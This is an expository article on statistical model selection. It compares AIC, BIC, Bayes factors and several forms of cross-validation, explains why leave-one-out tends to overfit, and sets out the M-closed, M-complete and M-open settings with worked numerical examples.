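# Consistent and predictive model selection: leave-d-out cross-validation and the M-closed and M-open settings

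## What can it mean to select the right model?

Model selection means using data to choose one statistical model from a list of candidates. A statistical model is a family of probability distributions with some unknown parameters. For example, "the response is a straight-line function of x, plus normal noise" is a model whose parameters are the intercept, the slope and the variance of the noise. Fitting the model means estimating its parameters from the data, usually by maximum likelihood (choosing the values that give the observed data the highest probability) or, in regression, by least squares. Selection is a further step, in which an analyst who has fitted a straight line, a parabola and a cubic chooses one of them.

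In *Model Selection Techniques*, Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018) distinguish two reasons for selecting a model. One is to describe how the data arose, as when a geneticist wants to know which genes bring on a disease early. The other is to forecast well, in which case it may not matter which model supplies the forecasts. The right model can differ between the two aims, and the standard tools (AIC, BIC and the various kinds of cross-validation) do not serve both equally well.

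### Fit to old data and loss on new data

Schwarz (1978), in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, used the degree of a polynomial regression as a typical example of choosing a model's dimension, and pointed out that maximum likelihood always selects the highest degree. A polynomial model includes every lower-degree model as the case where the extra coefficients are zero, so adding a term can only improve the fit to the data or leave it unchanged.

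A least-squares fit has a larger expected squared error on new data than on the data used to fit it. Suppose we have 100 observations from a straight line plus noise of variance 1. Let p be a model's number of coefficients, and let its misfit be the mean squared difference between the true line and the model's best approximation to it. A straight-line model has a misfit of 0, and we suppose the line is steep enough that a constant has a misfit of 0.50. The least-squares algebra in Shao's *An Asymptotic Theory for Linear Model Selection* (1997) implies that the expected squared error is misfit + 1 − p/100 on the data used for fitting and misfit + 1 + p/100 on new observations at the same values of x.

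| Candidate | p | Misfit | Expected error, old data | Expected error, new data | Expected excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 0.50 | 1.49 | 1.51 | 0.51 |
| Straight line | 2 | 0 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 0 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.03 |
| Cubic | 4 | 0 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 0.04 |

Error on the old data falls all the way down the table. Error on new data is lowest for the straight line and then rises by 0.01 with each added coefficient. The gap between the two is 2p/100, because fitting some of the noise in the sample lowers the error on the old data by p/100 and raises the error on new data by the same amount. The last column gives the excess loss, which is the error on new data minus 1, the variance of the noise that remains unpredictable even when the true line is known.

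If the true function were not a polynomial, the misfit would shrink with each added degree without reaching zero. The best degree would be the one beyond which another term reduces the misfit by less than the 0.01 it adds in estimation error. With more data, each term adds less estimation error, so the best degree would rise with n.

### The log-score and KL divergence

Squared error judges a single predicted number. Much of the theory concerns models that predict a whole distribution, and the usual measure for those is the log-score: the logarithm of the probability (or density) that the model gave to what then happened. Call the data-generating distribution p\* and the model's prediction q. The expected log-score lost by predicting with q instead of p\* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

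$$\mathrm{KL}(p_*\,\|\,q)=E_*[\log p_*(z)]-E_*[\log q(z)],$$

where the expectation runs over new data z from p\*. It is zero when q matches p\* and positive otherwise. For a fair coin and a model that puts the chance of heads at 0.6, it comes to about 0.02 per toss.

So KL divergence is an excess loss too. If the loss is minus the log-score, subtracting the loss of the true distribution leaves exactly the KL divergence (Arlot and Celisse, 2018, *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*). The optimism in the table also affects the log-score. A model's log-score on the data it was fitted to overestimates its expected log-score on a new dataset (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2016, *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*).

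### AIC, BIC and the Bayes factor

One remedy is to charge for parameters. Write $\hat\ell$ for the maximised log-likelihood of a candidate with p parameters. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria are

$$\mathrm{AIC}=-2\hat\ell+2p,\qquad \mathrm{BIC}=-2\hat\ell+p\log n,$$

and the analyst keeps the candidate with the smallest total. Both have the form $-2\hat\ell+\lambda p$, with λ = 2 for AIC and λ = log n for BIC.

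AIC estimates prediction loss. Zhang, Yang and Ding (2023), in *Information criteria for model selection*, derive it by comparing the fitted parameters with the true ones. On average, the fitted parameters have a log-likelihood p/2 higher than the true ones on the original sample, because they were fitted to it, and p/2 lower on a new sample of the same size. The total correction is p, or 2p on the scale of $-2\hat\ell$, which is the log-likelihood version of the 2p/100 gap above. The derivation assumes that the candidate model contains the true distribution. Takeuchi's version drops this assumption and replaces 2p with a quantity estimated from the data, but few people use it because it requires heavy computation.

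BIC comes from a different problem. Schwarz gave every candidate some prior probability of being true, assumed a fixed penalty for naming the wrong one, and asked which choice was best. The answer is the candidate with the highest posterior probability. When the prior probabilities are equal, that is the candidate with the largest marginal likelihood,

$$p(z\mid M)=\int p(z\mid\theta,M)\,\pi(\theta\mid M)\,d\theta,$$

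the probability that the model gives to the data z after averaging over its prior π on the parameters. With n observations the likelihood is appreciable only within a distance of order $n^{-1/2}$ of its peak in each of the p directions, so the integral is roughly the peak height times a constant times $n^{-p/2}$. Taking −2 times the logarithm turns this into $-2\hat\ell+p\log n$, plus a remainder (the prior is in there) that stays bounded as n grows.

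Schwarz added that, under these assumptions, Akaike's criterion could not be asymptotically optimal. That is correct, but it depends heavily on the assumption about penalties, which could vary from one error to another but had to stay between two fixed positive bounds. Prediction loss does not meet that condition, because choosing the quadratic when the truth is a line adds only 1/n to the expected squared error, an amount that goes to zero as n grows. The argument therefore does not cover an analyst who is penalized for bad predictions rather than for choosing the wrong model.

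The Bayes factor compares two candidates by the ratio of their marginal likelihoods,

$$B_{12}=\frac{p(z\mid M_1)}{p(z\mid M_2)}.$$

The posterior odds of the two models are their prior odds multiplied by the Bayes factor B₁₂. Since BIC approximates −2 log p(z | M), 2 log B₁₂ is roughly BIC₂ − BIC₁.

AIC and BIC can easily disagree. Suppose that with n = 100 the quadratic raises the maximised log-likelihood by 1.5 over the straight line, so that $-2\hat\ell$ falls by 3. AIC's penalty for the extra coefficient is 2, so it selects the quadratic. BIC's penalty is log 100, about 4.6, so it selects the line, with an implied Bayes factor of about 2.2 in the line's favour. This figure is rough, because the bounded remainder need not be small and a different prior on the curvature could change the factor noticeably. BIC has the larger penalty from n = 8 onwards.

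The penalties can also be read as significance levels. Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2015), in *Bridging AIC and BIC*, do this for autoregressions, which predict each value of a time series from the few values before it. Under AIC, adding one more past value corresponds to a test at the 15.7% level, whatever the sample size. Under BIC, the level is 3.2% at n = 100 and 0.24% at n = 10,000.

### Cross-validation

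The other remedy is to keep some data back and use them as the new data. It needs no likelihood and no count of parameters, so it also works for procedures that have neither. The simplest version is the hold-out method:

1. Split the n observations at random into n − d for fitting and d for testing.
2. Fit every candidate to the n − d observations.
3. Predict the d held-out observations with each fitted candidate and average the loss.
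4. Keep the candidate with the smallest average, and refit it to all n observations.

A single split wastes data and depends on luck. The remaining schemes repeat the first three steps over several splits and average the results before choosing. If S is the collection of test sets, each of size d, the score of candidate m is

$$\mathrm{CV}_d(m)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i\in s}\mathrm{loss}\big(\hat m_{-s},z_i\big),$$

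where $\hat m_{-s}$ is the candidate after fitting to everything outside s. The schemes differ in d and in the choice of S.

In K-fold cross-validation, the analyst shuffles the data, splits them into K parts of about equal size, and tests on each part once after fitting the model to the other K − 1. The test set size d is therefore about n/K, and each candidate model is fitted K times. Vehtari and colleagues give K = 10 as a typical value.

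Leave-one-out (LOO) takes this to its limit, with K = n and d = 1. The analyst drops the first observation, fits to the other n − 1, predicts the missing one, puts it back, and goes on to the second. In principle this takes n fits. For least squares one fit is enough, because the leave-one-out error for observation i equals its ordinary residual divided by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ (the leverage) measures how strongly that observation pulls the fitted curve towards itself. The Bayesian version uses the log-score and averages over the posterior instead of plugging in fitted values:

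$$\mathrm{elpd}_{\mathrm{loo}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid y_{-i}),$$

with $y_{-i}$ standing for all the data except $y_i$. Vehtari and colleagues approximate it from a single fit by reweighting the posterior draws.

Leave-d-out cross-validation holds out d observations at a time, with d anywhere from 1 to nearly n. In the exhaustive form, S contains every subset of size d, which quickly becomes infeasible because there are about 40 billion subsets when n = 40 and d = 25. Analysts therefore draw subsets at random or use a balanced design, in which every observation appears in the same number of test sets, as does every pair. Shao used 80 random subsets for this n and d.

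All of these scores estimate the loss of a model fitted to n − d observations, but the analyst will use a model fitted to all n. The difference is negligible with LOO, and with ten folds it is usually small compared with the noise in the estimate. When d is most of the sample, the score estimates the loss of a model fitted to far fewer observations than the analyst has.

### Selection consistency

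Suppose the candidates are polynomials of degree 0 to 4 and the data come from a straight line. The candidates of degree 1 to 4 are all correct, in the sense that some choice of coefficients reproduces the line exactly. The "true model" is the smallest correct candidate, which here has degree 1. Zhang and colleagues point out that the number of correct candidates depends on the true curve. Only one would be correct if the curve had degree 4, and none would be if it were the exponential function eˣ.

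Let m₀ be the true model and $\hat m$ the one that the method selects. The method has selection consistency if

$$P(\hat m=m_0)\to 1\quad\text{as } n\to\infty.$$

A correct model with one superfluous term counts as a failure, just as a wrong model does. (Shao's own definition asks for the candidate with the smallest loss. When the list includes a correct model whose size does not grow with n, that candidate is the true model for large n, so the two definitions agree there.)

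Consistency is a statement about a limit, so no experiment can verify it directly. Simulations can only measure how often a method finds the true model at a given n. *What is in the model?*, a 2025 comparison of variable-selection methods, uses such a rate as its stand-in for consistency and finds the highest rates for BIC, given a good search through the candidates. Shao simulated 1,000 datasets of 40 observations from the line 1 + 2x, with polynomials up to degree 4 as candidates. AIC selected the straight line in 72.5% of the datasets, LOO in 73.8%, a criterion almost identical to BIC in 91.6%, and leave-25-out in all of them. Whenever a method missed, it chose a polynomial of too high a degree.

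### Asymptotic efficiency

The forecaster's standard makes no mention of a true model. Let Lₙ(m) be the excess loss of candidate m after fitting to the n observations. A method is asymptotically efficient if

$$\frac{L_n(\hat m)}{\min_m L_n(m)}\to 1\quad\text{in probability as } n\to\infty.$$

The denominator is the loss of someone who knows the future errors of every fitted candidate and picks the best. The method's loss must match this loss in the limit, though the method may select a different model each time. AIC shares this aim. *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* (2026) describes it as designed for predictive efficiency rather than for recovering the smallest correct model.

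The definition uses excess loss because raw loss would make it nearly empty. Ding and colleagues, in their 2018 overview, show this with two autoregressions. The data come from an AR(2), in which each value depends on the two before it. The analyst also fits an AR(3), whose third coefficient is really zero. With noise variance σ², the expected squared prediction errors are approximately

$$\sigma^2+\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\ \text{ for AR(2)},\qquad \sigma^2+\frac{3\sigma^2}{n}\ \text{ for AR(3)}.$$

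The ratio of the first to the second is 0.990 at n = 100 and 0.9999 at n = 10,000, and it tends to 1. By that measure an AR(3) is as good as an AR(2), and so is a model with ten useless terms, because almost all of each model's loss is noise that no model can predict. Subtracting σ² from both leaves 2/n and 3/n, whose ratio is 2/3 for every n. The straight line and the quadratic in the table above are the same case, with excess losses of 0.02 and 0.03.

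The value 2/3 is a ratio of expected losses. In a single sample the ratio is random, because it depends on how much noise the superfluous coefficient fits. For regression with normal noise, the distribution Shao gives for two nested correct models implies that this ratio can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that its average is also 2/3.

### Predicting well without the true model

Efficiency can therefore be as demanding as consistency. A method that keeps choosing the AR(3) with some fixed probability is not consistent, and it is not efficient either, because its excess loss does not approach the best available. Shao proved that the two properties coincide when the true model has a fixed size, the number of parameters stays small relative to n, and the misfit of the incorrect candidates does not vanish.

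In practice, an analyst can still predict nearly as well as possible without identifying the true model. In the table, someone who picks the quadratic has an expected error of 1.03 when 1.02 was possible, and with 10,000 observations the difference is one part in ten thousand. A forecaster who cares about total error will not notice, but the wrong choice matters to the geneticist, who now believes in an effect that does not exist.

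Even under the strict definition, a method can be asymptotically efficient without selecting the true model. Suppose the true model grows with the sample and the only other candidate has one superfluous parameter. When the models have 50 and 51 parameters, the ratio of their expected excess losses is 50/51, or about 0.98, and it tends to 1 as the models grow. Shao notes that every selection method is then asymptotically efficient. This includes always choosing the larger model, which is never the true one.

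In small samples, the true model may not predict best. Ding and colleagues generated series from an AR(10) model and fitted autoregressions up to order 15. Order 10 predicted best with 2,000 or 3,000 observations, but not with 100 or 500, because estimating all ten coefficients then added more error than leaving some out.

When no candidate is correct, m₀ does not exist and consistency is undefined. Arlot and Celisse observe that this is true in many applications, and that of the two properties only efficiency is then meaningful. Bayesian statisticians call the setting M-closed if the true model is on the list and M-open if it is not, with M-complete as a third case. In one of Shao's simulations, the data came from the curve exp(2x) and the candidates were the same five polynomials, none of which is the true model. Every method chose degree 4 in all 1,000 datasets.

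The best candidate in such a setting also changes with the sample size. Ding and colleagues fitted autoregressions to a moving-average series, in which each value combines the current noise with the previous noise. No autoregression of finite order reproduces such a series. The order that predicted best rose as the sample grew. At n = 500, AIC selected an average order of 9.3 and BIC 5.4. The smallest excess loss among the candidates was on average 77% of the excess loss of AIC's choice and 56% of BIC's. When Ding and colleagues drew the data from an AR(3) instead, the figures were 78% for AIC and 99% for BIC.

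## What do M-closed, M-complete and M-open mean?

The M in these terms stands for the list of candidate models. Bernardo and Smith set out the three settings in their 1994 textbook *Bayesian Theory*, and their definitions depend on what the analyst believes about the list. Gutiérrez-Peña (2022), in *Model selection as point estimation*, restates them as follows:

- M-closed: the analyst believes that one of the candidates is true, without knowing which.
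- M-complete (Bernardo and Smith wrote "M-completed"): the analyst regards the candidates only as the models currently available for comparison, and judges them against a separate model that expresses what the analyst actually believes.
- M-open: the analyst regards the candidates in the same way but has no separate belief model, perhaps for lack of "the time or competence to provide it".

Two analysts with the same data and the same list of candidate models can therefore be in different settings, if one believes that the list contains the true model and the other does not.

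### What each setting lets the analyst do

An M-closed problem can be as simple as two coins in a drawer, one fair and one bent so that it lands heads 60% of the time. Someone takes out a coin without looking and tosses it 100 times. One of the two models is true, so it makes sense to give each a prior probability of 1/2 and to update it. If the coin lands heads 58 times, the Bayes factor is 1.2⁵⁸ × 0.8⁴², or about 3.3 in favour of the bent coin, and the probability that the coin is bent rises to 0.77. The analyst can predict the next toss without choosing a model. Bayesian model averaging weights each model's prediction by its posterior probability,

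$$p(\tilde y\mid y)=\sum_k p(\tilde y\mid y,M_k)\,p(M_k\mid y),$$

where y is the data and ỹ a future observation. Here it gives a 0.577 chance of heads. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, note that this average is optimal if the prior is correct.

For an M-complete problem, take a bus company with a detailed simulation of one of its routes, which it trusts. Its drivers need a rule of thumb that fits on a card. Nobody thinks that either of the two proposed rules is true, so it is pointless to ask how probable they are. But the company can work out how well each rule would predict if the simulation were right. Vehtari and Ojanen (2012), in *A survey of Bayesian predictive methods for model assessment, selection and comparison*, write this as an expected score,

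$$\bar u(M_k)=\int u(M_k,\tilde y)\,p(\tilde y\mid y,M_*)\,d\tilde y,$$

in which u is the score for predicting ỹ with candidate M_k, and M_* is the belief model (or reference model). Suppose the simulation puts the chance of a late bus at 30%, one rule puts it at 25% and the other at 40%. Under the log-score the rules lose 0.006 and 0.022 per journey compared with the simulation, so the company prints the 25% rule.

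Those losses are KL divergences from the belief model, so the belief model beats every other candidate on this score. The score does not account for reasons to want a simpler model, such as cheaper measurements or easier communication. Vehtari and Ojanen also stress that the answer depends heavily on the quality of the belief model.

Comparing candidates with a reference model can also show that all of them are poor, which posterior model probabilities cannot show because they always sum to one over the candidates. *Comparing and weighting imperfect models using D-probabilities* (2016) includes a simulation that compares two candidates with a nonparametric reference model. The larger candidate received a relative probability of 1, but both had absolute scores close to zero, which suggests that neither fitted.

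A shop that wants to predict a regular customer's next basket has an M-open problem. Its candidates might be "the same as last week" and "the average basket of similar customers". The shop doesn't believe either one is true, and it has no fuller model of the customer to judge them by. It can hide some past weeks, predict them with each rule and compare the errors. The hidden weeks stand in for future ones, as the test set does in any cross-validation. This avoids the need for a belief model, but the comparison is noisy, and with a finite number of hidden weeks the shop may remain quite uncertain which rule is better. *Bayesian Model Averaging in the M-Open Framework* (2013) treats a model in this setting as an action that the analyst may take, rather than as an unknown state of nature.

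One analysis can combine these approaches. In regression, predicting at new values of x requires some assumption about how x varies, and x is usually harder to model than the response given x. Vehtari and Ojanen therefore allow an analysis to use a belief model for the response and reuse the observed x values.

Many analysts also assign probabilities to models they do not believe. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) treats M-open as the more realistic setting for economics, and says the main objection to model averaging in that setting is that it assigns prior probabilities to models that are all known to be false. Vehtari and Ojanen write that M-closed, read literally, applies to little besides computer simulations, but that it is often reasonable to proceed as if one believed in the list of models, because model averaging has predicted well in practice. That defence supports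 the averaged predictions but gives no meaning to a statement such as "model 2 has a 90% probability of being true".

### How usage varies

Later definitions often replace the analyst's belief with a fact about the world. For Yao and colleagues, M-closed means the true model is among the candidates. M-complete means the true model exists but is not among them, and the analyst still uses the candidates because they are easier to compute or explain. M-open means the analyst knows the true model is not among the candidates and cannot specify it.

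Clarke, Clarke and Yu (2013), in *Prediction in M-complete Problems with Limited Sample Size*, separate the settings differently. In their M-complete problems, a true model exists that people can imagine but cannot write down, because it is too complicated or some of its parts are unknown. They reserve M-open for data sources with no true model at all. Their example is the collected works of Shakespeare, read as a sequence of letters. Someone might predict the next letter better than by guessing, but in their view it makes no sense to model the mechanism that produced the letters. They say the same of the nucleotide sequence in a chromosome and of a consumer's purchases over time, so they would agree about the shop.

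The dispute is over what "complete" requires. In *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015), the M-complete view uses a reference model without assuming a true one. Clarke and colleagues assume that a true model exists, without requiring it to be written explicitly, because its existence lets them split prediction error into bias and variance. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) adopts M-complete as its working assumption for a similar reason, since a theorem about growing samples requires a data-generating process that is at least conceivable.

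There is also a looser, two-way usage, in which M-open covers every list that lacks the true model. It appears in the economics review, in the abstract of Yao and colleagues' own paper, and in *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, a blog post. The label for a given problem then depends on the author:

| Situation | Yao and colleagues (strict definitions) | Clarke and colleagues | Two-way usage |
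|---|---|---|---|
| The true model is on the list | M-closed | M-closed | M-closed |
| It is off the list, and the analyst can write it down | M-complete | M-complete | M-open |
| It is off the list, and the analyst can imagine it but not write it down | M-open | M-complete | M-open |
| Nobody can conceive of a true model | M-open | M-open | M-open |

The M-open setting probably covers most applied work, and its strict definitions differ. For instance, Clarke and colleagues argue that an example Clyde had presented as M-open was just a very complex M-complete problem. Readers of a claim about "the M-open case" have to check which definition the author uses, because a method that needs a reference model is available in the M-complete setting but not in the M-open one.

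### Parametric, nonparametric and misspecified

Ding and colleagues instead call a problem parametric, and the list well specified, if some candidate with some parameter values reproduces the data-generating distribution p\* exactly. Otherwise, they call the problem nonparametric and the list misspecified. Roughly, the parametric case corresponds to M-closed, and the nonparametric case to both M-complete and M-open.

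The match is imperfect because these terms describe only the list and p\*, not what the analyst knows, so they cannot separate M-complete from M-open. By Bernardo and Smith's definition, an analyst can also be in the M-closed setting with a misspecified list, for example if the drawer held a third coin that nobody had mentioned.

"Nonparametric" also describes models flexible enough to fit almost any curve or distribution, and an analyst can use such a model without being in a nonparametric problem in Ding and colleagues' sense. Vehtari and Ojanen count a prior over a space of functions as M-closed, because the analyst believes that the truth lies somewhere in that space. Gutiérrez-Peña uses a prior over all probability distributions (a Dirichlet process) as the belief model in an M-complete analysis, with parametric models as simpler substitutes for it. If that prior carries no weight, the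 belief about future data is just the observed sample, and a candidate's expected log-score becomes its average log-score on the data already seen. The M-complete analysis then reuses the sample without holding anything out, so the score is optimistic.

### Cases that are hard to classify

Researchers who run simulations often know the true model and leave it off the candidate list. In *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Stacking via Markovian Spatiotemporal Propagation*, Presicce and Banerjee (2026) generated spatial data over time from a model with two fixed settings, 0.8 for the share of the variation that is spatial and 4 for the rate at which correlation fades with distance. Their M-closed list has nine candidates, including that pair. For their M-open list they drew the nine candidates at random, which excludes the true pair with probability one. They acknowledge that the second experiment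 could also count as M-complete under Bernardo and Smith's stricter scheme, and that the original definitions let the two classes overlap. They keep the M-open label because their method, stacking, averages the candidates' predictions without ever constructing or using a reference model.

That choice is sensible if the label is meant to describe the method's position. The experimenters could write the truth down, so the problem is M-complete for them, but an analyst with only the data would have to treat it as M-open. Having a reference model does not always help. In another of the D-probability simulations, the truth contained a rapid, subtle oscillation that the reference model missed. The candidates then looked about as close to the truth as they had without the oscillation, and the paper describes this case as close to M-open.

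A true model can be on the list and still have too many parameters to estimate well. Suppose the truth is a slightly curved parabola, the noise has variance 1, and the best straight line has a misfit of 0.002. By the least-squares formula used earlier for polynomials, the expected excess loss is 0.002 + 2/n for the line and 3/n for the parabola, so the line predicts better until n reaches 500. The problem is M-closed at every n, but a forecaster with 100 observations should choose the line, even though it is false. Ding and colleagues call such a problem "practically nonparametric", and their AR(10) experiment is an example.

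The opposite case is a wrong model whose error is too small to detect. Let the true curve be eˣ, observed at evenly spaced points between 0 and 1 with noise of variance 1. The same formula gives:

| Candidate | Misfit | Predicts best when n is |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.0039 | below about 256 |
| Parabola | 0.000028 | about 256 to 36,000 |
| Cubic | 0.0000001 | above about 36,000 |

No candidate is correct, but at n = 1,000 the parabola's misfit is about a hundredth of its estimation error. The true curve's log-likelihood exceeds that of the best parabola by only 0.014 on average, which is too little for any test to detect. Clarke and colleagues count a problem as M-closed when the error from misspecification is negligible compared with the other errors, so this problem is M-closed by their definition. At a million observations the misfit is nine times the estimation error, and the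 problem would no longer qualify if the list of candidates stopped at the parabola. Their definition is practical, but it makes the setting depend on n. It cannot be used in a theorem about selection consistency, because no fixed misfit is negligible in the limit.

Some true functions are so irregular that this kind of approximation hardly helps. Clarke and colleagues suggest the Doppler function as an example, a wave that oscillates faster and faster as x approaches zero. At moderate sample sizes, modelling it better near zero may increase variance as much as it reduces bias. They place such problems on the border between M-complete and M-open, where their predictors sometimes defaulted to the simplest model available.

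Finally, the list of candidates may grow with n, as Ding and colleagues allow. Suppose the analyst considers polynomials up to degree √n. If the truth is a polynomial of degree 12, the list includes a correct model once n reaches 144, and the problem is M-closed from then on. If the truth is eˣ, no candidate is correct at any n, although the misfit of the largest candidate tends to zero. Clarke and colleagues would call the truth a limit point of the models. Still, only asymptotic efficiency applies, as with any list that never contains the truth.

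### What "the best model" can refer to

In an M-closed problem, the phrase may mean the true model or the candidate that predicts best after fitting to the n observations. With the gentle parabola, these are different models below n = 500 and the same model above it. A Bayesian may instead mean the candidate with the highest posterior probability, which in a given sample may be neither of these.

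In an M-complete problem, the best candidate is the one with the highest expected score under the belief model, so a better simulation of the bus route could change which rule is chosen.

When the true model is not among the candidates and nobody can write it down, "best" has two common meanings. It can mean the candidate closest to p\* in KL divergence when its parameters take their ideal values. Yao and colleagues note that Bayesian model averaging eventually puts all its weight on this candidate. Ding and colleagues instead define the best candidate as the one with the smallest loss once its parameters have been estimated from n observations. For eˣ and the three candidates above, the cubic is closest at every sample size, but the best predictor is the line at n = 100 and the parabola at n = 1,000. If Clarke and colleagues are right that some data sources have no true model, then those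 sources have no p\*, and analysts can compare the candidates only by how well they predict the outcomes that occur.

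## Why does leave-one-out keep choosing models that are too large?

When Shao simulated 40 observations from a straight line, LOO chose a polynomial whose degree was too high in about a quarter of the datasets. With a million observations, it would still do so about 24% of the time, because LOO behaves like AIC in large samples, and AIC's chance of adding an unnecessary parameter does not go to zero as n grows.

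### What a superfluous parameter gains

Lei (2017), in *Cross-Validation with Confidence*, uses about the simplest pair of nested correct models. The data are normal noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The small model always predicts 0, and the large model estimates the mean from the sample, which is superfluous because the true mean is 0.

Using the sample mean ȳ instead of 0 raises twice the log-likelihood by exactly nȳ². At every sample size, √n ȳ is a standard normal variable, so its square, the gain, has a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. More data bring ȳ closer to 0 but also increase the gain from any given ȳ, and the two effects cancel.

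The same holds in large samples for most smooth models. If the larger of two nested correct models has q superfluous parameters, then

$$2(\hat\ell_{\text{large}}-\hat\ell_{\text{small}})\;\to\;\chi^2_q\quad\text{in distribution.}$$

The average gain is q and AIC's penalty is 2q, so AIC selects the larger model whenever the chi-square variable exceeds 2q. With one superfluous parameter this happens about 16% of the time, and *Model selection for stochastic dynamics* (2025) uses this to show that AIC is inconsistent. Sutherland, Hare and colleagues (2023), in *Practical advice on variable selection and reporting using Akaike information criterion*, simulated 1,000 datasets of 150 observations with one useful covariate and one useless one. AIC ranked the model with both covariates first in 12.8% of the datasets, somewhat less often than the theory predicts.

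BIC's penalty is log n per parameter, so its chance of adding one superfluous parameter is about 3% at n = 100 and 0.9% at n = 1,000, and it tends to zero as n grows. AIC and BIC differ in a similar way when a single dataset keeps growing. For factor analysis, *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* bounds the gain of an overfitted model by a multiple of log log n. BIC's penalty eventually exceeds any such bound, but AIC's fixed penalty does not. The paper does not prove that AIC overfits in this setting. It shows only that the argument for BIC does not carry over to AIC.

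AIC is less likely to add a large block of superfluous parameters all at once. The probability is 7.5% for a block of five and 2.9% for a block of ten. But an analyst who can add variables one at a time has more chances to go wrong. With k superfluous variables, uncorrelated with each other and with the rest, AIC leaves all of them out with probability 0.843ᵏ in large samples. Shao's regression experiment, with 40 observations and all subsets of five variables (one of them the constant) as candidates, roughly follows this rule even though nothing forced its variables to be uncorrelated. The last three columns give the share of 1,000 datasets in which each method selected the true model:

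| Superfluous variables | 0.843ᵏ | AIC | LOO | Criterion close to BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 56.7% | 48.4% | 80.4% |
| 2 | 71% | 68.3% | 64.1% | 88.1% |
| 1 | 84% | 79.4% | 80.1% | 93.9% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |

### Stone's equivalence

LOO involves no count of parameters, so it is not obvious why it should resemble AIC. In least squares, the reason is visible in the shortcut formula for the leave-one-out error, eᵢ/(1 − hᵢ), where eᵢ is the residual. When the leverage hᵢ is small, the square of this is about eᵢ²(1 + 2hᵢ). The leverages always sum to p, so

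$$\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{e_i^2}{(1-h_i)^2}\;\approx\;\sum_{i=1}^n e_i^2+2\sigma^2p.$$

Dividing by the noise variance σ² gives AIC for a regression with known variance, apart from a constant that is the same for every candidate.

Stone (1977), in *An Asymptotic Equivalence of Choice of Model by Cross-Validation and Akaike's Criterion*, derived the general version. The sum of the leave-one-out log-scores is asymptotically $\hat\ell-p$, and −2 times this is AIC. The derivation, which Stone called heuristic, assumes that:

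- the analyst uses the log-score and fits each candidate by maximum likelihood
- the observations are a random sample
- the log-density is twice differentiable in the parameters
- the maximum likelihood estimate is unique, both for the full sample and after the removal of any one observation
- the candidate is correct.

Without the last assumption, the correction becomes tr(J⁻¹V) instead of p, where V is the variance of the gradient of one observation's log-density and J is minus the expected second derivative of that log-density. If the model is correct, J and V are equal and the trace is p. This trace is Takeuchi's correction, so LOO adjusts for a wrong model automatically.

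Stone also considered two nested true models, the larger with q extra parameters. In large samples, the larger model's leave-one-out score minus the smaller's is distributed as ½χ²_q − q. Stone took this as showing how the method favours the simpler model, and on average it does, by q/2. But when q = 1, the larger model still scores higher 16% of the time, and this percentage does not shrink as n grows further because the expression does not depend on n.

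### Why noise decides

Lei splits the comparison into signal and noise. Let μ̂ be the mean of the training data and ε̄ the mean of the test data in the example above. The large model's test error minus the small model's is

$$\hat\mu^2-2\hat\mu\,\bar\varepsilon.$$

The first term is the real loss from using μ̂ instead of 0. The second is noise, which makes the large model look better when the training and test means happen to fall on the same side of zero.

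Leave-one-out fits both models to n − 1 observations, which makes them nearly identical. At n = 100, their predictions typically differ by about 0.1, while each test observation has a standard deviation of 1. The real difference in loss is of order 1/n. The noise in a single comparison is of order 1/√n, and averaging over n test observations reduces it to order 1/n as well. A larger sample shrinks the real difference and the noise at the same rate, so the chance of a wrong choice stays the same.

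*A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) gives two requirements for cross-validation to find the better model. First, the worse model's excess loss must exceed the better one's by at least some constant fraction. Second, the estimates must be precise enough to detect this gap in predictive accuracy. Two nested correct models of fixed size meet the first requirement, but leave-one-out's estimates are not precise enough to meet the second.

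A common explanation for LOO's poor record is that it has a high variance compared with five-fold or ten-fold cross-validation. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) finds the opposite under typical conditions, with LOO at the low-variance end of the K-fold family, although this is not guaranteed mathematically. That result concerns the estimated error of one model, and selection depends on the difference between two. Still, Lei's example points the same way. With normal noise and folds of equal size, one can work out how often K-fold cross-validation chooses the superfluous mean:

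| Folds | Chance of choosing the larger model |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 21% |
| 10 | 18% |
| n (LOO, n = 100) | 16% |

The first three figures are the same at every sample size. Ten-fold cross-validation penalizes each parameter by about 2.1 on average, slightly more than AIC does, but the comparison is noisier and the method overfits more often. Lei notes that the probability of overfitting in this example stays above zero for any number of folds.

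### The error is one-sided

In large samples, LOO rarely leaves out a real effect of fixed size. If a candidate model lacks a relevant variable, its excess loss stays above a positive constant as n grows, while the noise in the averaged comparison shrinks like 1/√n. Suppose a standardised covariate has a coefficient of 0.3 and the noise has variance 1. Including the covariate raises twice the log-likelihood by about 9 on average at n = 100 and 36 at n = 400. AIC would miss the effect in about 6% of samples at n = 100 and about two in a million at n = 400, and LOO's rates would be approximately the same. BIC would miss it in about 20% of samples at n = 100 and 0.02% at n = 400.

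A low penalty therefore helps keep weak effects in the model. Sutherland and colleagues also simulated a dataset of 200 observations with four real effects of decreasing size and two useless covariates. AIC kept all four effects and dropped both useless covariates. Two of the effects had p-values of 0.067 and 0.154, so BIC and a test at the 5% level would both have dropped them.

Shao proved the general result for linear regression in 1997. Theorem 1 of that paper concerns criteria with a penalty of 2 per parameter:

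- If exactly one candidate is correct and its size is fixed, the method is consistent.
- If no candidate is correct, the method is asymptotically efficient.
- If two or more correct candidates have a fixed size, the method is not asymptotically efficient, and so not consistent either.

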